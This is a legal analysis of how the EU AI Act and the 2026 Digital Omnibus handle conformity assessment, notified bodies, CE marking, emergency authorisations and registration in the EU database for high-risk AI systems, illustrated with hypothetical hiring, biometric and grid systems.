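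Jacobs and colleagues, who all work at the German Accreditation Body, considered this a serious gap. Under several product laws, an assessor can approve a specimen of a product without auditing the company that makes it. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have added the quality management assessment but deleted the rules on technical documentation. They warned that, in some cases, an assessor could then have approved the company's procedures without examining the AI system.

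The final Omnibus requires both, along with periodic audits. The change is modest for medical devices, since most makers of higher-risk devices already undergo quality audits and may add the AI Act's procedures to their existing quality management system. It alters the structure of the assessment for products that an assessor could previously approve without such an audit, and Recital 124 no longer describes Article 43(3) accurately in those cases.

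Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, as with many toys. If the toy contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies cited AI standards or common specifications covering all of Articles 8 to 15. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that, under a literal reading of the original Article 6(1), the AI in a toy that meets the standards would not be high-risk, because the toy does not need third-party assessment. The condition about AI standards would then have no purpose, so they argued that classification should ignore the option to rely on standards. The Omnibus's new Article 43(3) supports their reading, because it refers to high-risk products whose manufacturers may still rely on standards.

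Another gap concerns custom-made medical devices, most of which the Medical Devices Regulation exempts from third-party assessment even if their risks are high. AI in such a device is therefore not high-risk under Article 6(1), so neither the assessment nor the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 apply to it. This probably affects few devices today, but the number could grow if doctors start ordering AI software designed for individual patients.

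### Why most providers assess themselves

Recital 125 justifies limiting outside assessment of Annex III systems "at least in an initial phase" on the grounds that professional certifiers have their experience in product safety and that these systems pose different risks. The recital exempts only biometrics from this limit. Article 43 is more lenient, allowing even biometric providers to assess their own systems once they can apply suitable standards.

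As a result, a notified body must examine stroke-detection software, while the provider alone checks software that assesses asylum or loan applicants. Outside assessment arguably matters more for asylum and credit, because the harm is harder to see. People notice at once when a lift stops between floors, but a rejected job applicant does not know how the software ranked the others, and it may take thousands of rankings to show that the software disadvantages women. The provider can obtain that evidence, but it has a commercial interest in concluding that the software is acceptable.

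The best argument for the present arrangement is that outside assessors lack the relevant expertise. A laboratory that tests pacemakers has no established method for deciding how large a difference between men's and women's results is acceptable in a hiring tool. It would have to rely on the same unfinished standards as the provider. Outside assessors also have a conflict of interest, because the provider usually chooses and pays them.

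Another argument against compulsory outside assessment is that it would add to companies' compliance costs. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the Commission originally put the maximum compliance cost for companies at €10,000 but later acknowledged that several of its estimates could be too low. The Omnibus gives smaller companies some relief by letting them provide their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

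Both arguments support self-assessment more strongly as a starting point than as a permanent rule. Certifiers can acquire expertise, and a fee that is too high for a start-up may be trivial for a bank. Article 43(6) therefore lets the Commission extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to the other Annex III systems through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

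The capacity condition could delay any extension for a long time. The Commission must consider assessment bodies' capacity before it acts, but those bodies have little reason to hire experts in recruitment or credit scoring until the law creates demand for such experts. The Omnibus added a list of codes that define what each body may assess, and its Annex III codes cover only biometric systems, so a body cannot currently obtain a designation specifically for recruitment software. The Commission can add codes by delegated act, and doing so early would give bodies a reason to prepare.

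### How a notified body is designated

Each member state must have a notifying authority, which assesses and designates applicants and monitors them afterwards. Under the European Commission's *Article 28*, the state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body. The officials who decide on a designation must not have assessed the applicant, and the authority may not sell assessments or advice.

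Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 126* lists independence, competence, absence of conflicts of interest and suitable cybersecurity as the main requirements for notified bodies. Article 31 sets out these requirements in detail. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It must always have enough staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI, the data and the legal requirements. SpringLex's *Article 31 Requirements relating to notified bodies*, an unofficial copy of the text, includes the ban on activities that could compromise a notified body's judgement, "in particular" consultancy. A body that helped the casino's supplier write its risk-management file could not certify the system.

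Most applicants will probably prove their competence through accreditation, in which a national accreditation body checks them against an international standard. For Annex VII, the European association of accreditation bodies prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products. Jacobs and colleagues support this choice because Annex VII covers both the AI system and the company's procedures.

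Even an accredited body can issue certificates under the Act only after the notifying authority has notified the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it has proved its competence in another way. The notification uses the new codes. A body that wants to assess the casino system needs the code for remote biometric identification, which the authority can combine with the code for AI that processes images and video.

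If a notified body no longer meets the requirements, the notifying authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The Commission can also investigate, and may act itself if the member state does not.

Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five years for AI in Annex I products, and the notified body can renew them after a reassessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time. Providers can appeal the body's decisions. If a notified body loses its designation, the certificates it properly issued stay valid for nine months, provided that the authority in the provider's country confirms that the system poses no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for it.

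### The shortage of notified bodies

The rules on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, but it is unconfirmed how many bodies member states had notified under the Act by December 2026. Providers can look for a notified body in the public list that Article 35 requires the Commission to keep.

There is more evidence of delay than of progress in designating notified bodies. By August 2025, some member states were behind in appointing the authorities that designate assessors for medical AI, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*. In March 2026, Niestadt still listed the designation of assessment bodies as a bottleneck, and the Omnibus cites delays in national assessment frameworks as one reason for its amendments. The Commission planned guidelines on designation, according to its proposal posted on IPEX, a platform for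 parliamentary documents.

BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* reported in spring 2026 that DEKRA, a German testing company, was the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems. The accreditation shows that at least one body has the necessary expertise, but DEKRA still needs notification before it can issue certificates under the Act. If few others follow and the standards are also late, providers of biometric systems could have to queue for the same assessors before December 2027.

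The Omnibus is meant to speed up designation for bodies that already work under product laws. A body can submit one application and undergo one assessment for both the AI Act and the product law, but only if the product law provides for this. A body designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act.

Existing bodies may also assess AI before they obtain that designation, if their product-law notification already included a check of their independence and AI competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 of the Omnibus describes this as a power to assess AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. If the power ended after those 18 months, it would expire six months before the rules for AI in products begin on 2 August 2028, and would be useful only for early assessments. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for the application but no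 end date for the power, so a body that applies on time can reasonably argue that it may continue while it waits for a decision.

### Assessors outside the EU

Foreign assessors could ease the shortage. Recital 127 refers to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, and encourages the Commission to seek mutual recognition agreements, under which each side accepts assessments by the other's approved bodies. If the EU had such an agreement with Japan, a company in Tokyo could have its system assessed there before selling it in Europe.

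No foreign body can be recognised without an agreement, however competent it is. An existing agreement on other products is enough only if it also covers assessments under the AI Act. Under the recital, the foreign body should meet the Act's own requirements, but Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* also allows an "equivalent level of compliance". The article prevails, so the EU could recognise a body that follows different but equally strict national rules.

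### Changes after sale

A conformity assessment covers a system as it was when assessed, but software keeps changing. Under *Recital 128* of the AI Act, a high-risk system should be treated as new and undergo a new assessment when its intended purpose changes, or when a change such as a new operating system or software architecture "may affect" its compliance.

Article 3(23) is narrower than the recital, because it treats a modification as substantial only if the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it actually affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Moving the job-application software to a new operating system therefore requires no new assessment if everything works as before. The provider still has to test the software to confirm that it does, so the recital is a sensible guide to when the provider should look more closely.

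Providers could not market systems that keep learning after sale if every adjustment required a new assessment. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. For example, the job-application software might adjust itself every month based on which applicants employers invite to interviews. The documentation would allow it to change only the weights of experience, qualifications and languages, within fixed limits. Before each update, an automatic test would compare the results for men and women, and the software would keep its old weights if the difference exceeded a set value.

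If the weight given to experience rises within its limit and the software passes the test, the maker needs no new assessment. If the maker later adds a function that scores recorded interviews, the plan does not cover it. The new function very probably affects accuracy and the risk of discrimination, so the maker must assess the software again. The maker must also reassess the software if it starts selling it for choosing which employees to dismiss, because that is a new purpose.

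It is difficult to say how specific the plan must be. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the measures that keep the system compliant, whereas "The software may adapt to improve its performance" would cover almost any change. Under internal control, the provider alone judges before sale whether its description is detailed enough. Under Annex VII, the notified body reads the plan. The provider must also tell the body about later changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Jacobs and colleagues consider a single inspection inconclusive for systems that keep learning, because the systems' performance can deteriorate in use. Their argument applies especially to the job-application software, which no notified body will audit.

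A customer, such as an employer, that substantially modifies the software becomes its provider under Article 25 and must carry out the new assessment. This would be hard to do without the original maker's help, so the Omnibus requires the maker to supply, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

The concept of substantial modification also helps define the exemption for systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply. These systems lose the exemption if their design changes significantly, and recital 177 treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The maker of an old hiring tool can therefore keep the exemption as long as it avoids changes that would require a new assessment.

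## CE marking, emergency exceptions and the EU database

After a system passes its conformity assessment, the provider must sign an EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. The provider must also register most Annex III systems in the EU database before selling them.

### The declaration and the marking

The provider takes legal responsibility for the system by signing the declaration of conformity. Under Article 47, the declaration must identify the system, state that it meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, list any standards the provider applied, and give the signatory's name and function. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years and update it when necessary.

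The CE marking is the public sign of that declaration. Under Recital 129, products that contain high-risk AI should carry a physical marking and may also carry a digital one. Systems that exist only as software should carry a digital marking. Article 48 requires that users can easily reach a digital marking through the system's interface or a machine-readable code. The maker of the job-application software could put the marking on the login page.

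If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. If an Annex III system has a CE marking without a number, the buyer therefore knows that the provider carried out the assessment alone.

The CE marking does not prove that any authority has examined the system, and it does not cover how the customer uses the system. An employer who uses marked software to filter out older applicants can still break discrimination law. The marking also does not show which laws it covers. Stroke-detection software already carries the marking under the Medical Devices Regulation, and the marking will look the same once the AI Act's requirements apply to such software. A hospital will have to read the declaration of conformity to find out whether it covers the AI Act.

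Under recital 129, member states should not create "unjustified obstacles" for systems that comply with the Act and carry the CE marking. Portugal, for example, could not require the job-application software to pass a second bias test at a national laboratory before sale. An article of the Medical Devices Regulation forbids such restrictions, but the AI Act has no equivalent. The ban has to be inferred from the Act's purpose of setting uniform rules and the EU treaties' rules on free movement.

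Article 2(11) lets member states give workers stronger protection when employers use AI, so Portugal, for example, could require employers to consult staff before introducing it. Under Article 82, a national authority can also order the provider of a system that complies with the Act to remove any remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

### Using a system before its assessment

Recital 130 covers emergencies in which society needs a new technology quickly. Under Springlex's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* (2024), a market surveillance authority may, on a justified request, authorise a specific high-risk system that has not completed its conformity assessment. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The authorisation is temporary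 and applies only in that authority's country, and the provider must still finish the assessment.

The emergency exception lifts the conformity assessment procedure, but Article 46(3) still allows an authorisation only if the authority concludes that the system complies with Articles 8 to 15. Recital 130 omits this condition. Oddly, this means that an authority must judge the compliance of systems under internal control in an emergency, although no authority normally checks them before sale. The exception is therefore most useful for biometric systems, whose providers may otherwise have to wait for a notified body.

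The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states of the authorisation, though it may leave out sensitive operational data about police work. They have 15 days to object. If any of them objects, the Commission consults the authority's member state and the companies involved, then decides whether the authorisation was justified. If it was not, the authority must withdraw it.

Police and civil protection authorities may use an unassessed AI system before getting authorisation if people's lives are in specific, substantial and imminent danger, or for urgent and exceptional reasons of public security. They must request authorisation during the use or without undue delay afterwards. For example, if an earthquake overwhelms an emergency call centre, the civil protection authority may switch on unassessed software that ranks calls by urgency. Protecting the environment or industrial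 assets can justify an ordinary authorisation, but these grounds do not allow use before authorisation. Hospitals and grid operators must always get authorisation first.

If the authority refuses, the user must stop using the system at once and discard all results and outputs. The call centre would have to delete its rankings, even though the ambulances have already left. The rule is harder to apply to a criminal investigation. Suppose face recognition identified a suspect and officers then found a weapon in the suspect's home. The match is clearly an output, but Article 46 does not settle whether the weapon counts as a result. A court would probably have to decide that under national rules on evidence.

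For AI in products covered by the laws listed in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, Article 46(7) allows only the emergency exceptions in those laws.

### Four systems and their entries

Under Recital 131, the EU database is meant to help the authorities and inform the public. It covers only Annex III systems, so it does not include the stroke-detection software. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49 Registration*, providers must register themselves and their systems before sale or first use. The information they enter and who can read it depend on the system.

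| System | Place of registration | Who can see the entry | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-application software | EU database, public section | Everyone | Up to 13 fields |
| Police face recognition | EU database, restricted section | The Commission and the responsible national authorities | Up to 7 fields |
| Safety controller for a power grid | National register | Not specified in the Act | Not specified in the Act |
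| Tool that converts CVs to a uniform layout, exempt under Article 6(3) | EU database, public section | Everyone | Up to 7 fields |

The job-application software needs the most detailed entry. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, its maker gives contact details, the trade name, the intended purpose, a concise description of the input data and operating logic, the countries of sale, and whether the software is still on the market. The maker also uploads the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. It leaves the fields for a notified body's certificate empty because it used internal control.

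The instructions are probably the most useful part for outsiders. Article 13 requires them to include the system's accuracy and known risks and, when appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups. A journalist could therefore learn from the database that the software is less accurate for applicants with foreign degrees. The public cannot see the underlying tests, which remain in the technical documentation.

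Police face recognition is registered in a restricted section of the EU database, so the public can't find out there that the system exists. According to the version of Article 49(4) on ai-act-law.eu, the entry omits the description of the data and logic, the certificate, the declaration and the instructions. Supervisors who need these documents have to request them from the provider. The restriction applies only to systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control, so a supplier of face recognition to a casino has to register it publicly.

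A grid controller should be listed in a national register rather than the EU database, as should safety components for road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and water, gas and heating supplies. Recital 131 doesn't explain why, but a public European list of such components could help attackers. The Act doesn't prescribe what the national registers contain or require them to be public, so their content and accessibility may vary by country.

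The rule for exempt systems fits poorly with the rule for infrastructure. Article 49(2) requires providers to register every system they consider exempt under Article 6(3) in the EU database, with no exception for infrastructure. Read literally, the two rules give a public entry to a grid tool too minor to count as high-risk, but not to the controller that keeps the grid safe.

In an emergency authorisation, Article 46 lifts the duty to complete an assessment first, but not the duty to register. The call-ranking software would therefore need a public entry with a declaration of conformity, which its provider cannot truthfully sign until the assessment is complete.

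### Public authorities that use AI

Public authorities, EU institutions and anyone acting on their behalf must also register their use of a high-risk Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure. A city council that buys the job-application software links its entry to the maker's and adds a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment. It also adds a summary of its data protection impact assessment if it had to carry one out. Police and migration authorities omit both summaries and register in the restricted section. Under Article 26(8), a public authority that finds a system missing from the database may not use it and must inform the provider or distributor.

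A private employer has no such duty, so a job applicant can look up the software in the database but not which companies use it. Banks must assess the effect of their credit-scoring systems on fundamental rights, but they don't have to publish a summary in the database.

Recital 131, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*, says that other deployers should be entitled to register voluntarily, but the articles don't provide for this. The European Commission's *Article 71* assigns the deployer's fields only to public authorities and those acting for them. The Commission could still add a voluntary option to the database, since Article 71 doesn't forbid it, but a private company probably couldn't use the recital to demand one.

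Article 71 also makes the Commission responsible for the personal data in the database and requires public entries to be machine-readable, so researchers could download the entries for all hiring systems and compare them without opening each one. Entries about tests in real-world conditions are not public unless the provider agrees to publish them.

### The dispute over exempt systems

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish registration for systems that providers consider exempt under Article 6(3), according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Commission wanted to reduce the burden on companies whose systems work in a high-risk area but perform tasks that are not high-risk. The maker of the CV-formatting tool, for instance, would no longer have had to register it in the database for high-risk AI.

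According to *A view from Brussels*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole. The critics had the stronger argument. The provider alone decides whether its system is exempt, and an exemption saves it a great deal of work. An authority can demand the provider's written reasons, but only if it knows the system exists. Article 80 therefore directs authorities to use the database when they check for wrongly classified systems.

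Parliament and the Council restored the duty in their provisional deal, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. In recital 22 of the Omnibus, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but wants it to be simpler and more proportionate. The amended Annex VIII leaves these fields for an exempt system:

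- the provider's name, address and contact details
- the same details for anyone who submits the information on the provider's behalf
- the same details for the authorised representative, if there is one
- the trade name and any other reference that identifies the system
- the intended purpose
- the condition or conditions in Article 6(3) on which the provider relies
- the system's status, such as on the market, withdrawn or recalled

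The legislators deleted two fields: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states in which the system was available. *Annex II*, published by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, preserves their original wording.

Under the compromise, authorities can still find the system, which matters most. But the deletions save providers little work. Providers must still keep the full assessment ready for authorities, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), so a short summary would have taken them perhaps an hour. Without it, the public can see that the maker of the CV tool relies on the exception for narrow procedural tasks, but not why the maker thinks it applies. Authorities also lose the list of countries, so a Portuguese inspector can no longer filter the exempt systems for those on sale in Portugal.

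The restricted entry for police and migration tools omits even the condition the provider relies on. The legislators also seem to have overlooked that Article 49(4) still refers to the deleted field for member states.

### A prototype with test entries

The database is not yet in operation. The Commission will not open it until the second half of 2027, Henning (2026) reports in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, an article for the news site Euractiv.

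A website already online can mislead visitors because it looks like the finished register. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* calls it "the official database", but the page is also labelled "POC", for proof of concept. The Commission's *High-risk AI systems* page lists 23 systems, including one called "AI_BIAS" from a company called "AI Bias Provider" and a crop-monitoring tool in the category for essential services. Its *Deployments* page lists 22 uses, one of them by "HRAIS DEPLOYER1". These entries are almost certainly test data.

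The prototype shows how registration will probably work. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a provider first registers its company and proves its identity, using documents that vary between member states. It then fills in an online form for each system. The FAQ also says that every biometric system needs a notified body's certificate. This needs correcting before the launch, because a provider that uses internal control under Article 43 will not have one.

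### When registration becomes due

The Omnibus left it unclear when the registration requirement starts. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but registration is in Section 5, as the European Commission's *Article 49* confirms. Henning pointed out that companies might therefore still have had to register by 2 August 2026.

The better reading is that providers do not have to register before 2 December 2027. Article 49(1) applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and those systems become high-risk through Article 6(2), which is in Section 1. The exemption in Article 6(3) is in the same section, so until it applies, no provider can use it and become obliged to register an exempt system. Articles 16 and 26, which require providers and public deployers to comply with the registration rules, are in Section 3. An earlier duty would also make little practical sense, because the database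 does not exist yet and companies would have to upload declarations about requirements that do not yet apply.

The job-application software will need a database entry before sale if its maker first markets it after that date. Older tools can stay out of the database for now under the exemption for systems already on the market, so the public section may have few entries at first. If the Commission keeps to its plan, providers will have at most five months to enter their systems before the rules start.

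Under Article 5(2), which has applied since February 2025, police may use live face recognition in public places only if they have registered the system in the EU database. The Omnibus did not postpone this condition. Read strictly, it rules out any non-urgent use until the database opens. In urgent cases, police may start before registering but must then register without undue delay, which they cannot currently do because the database is not open.
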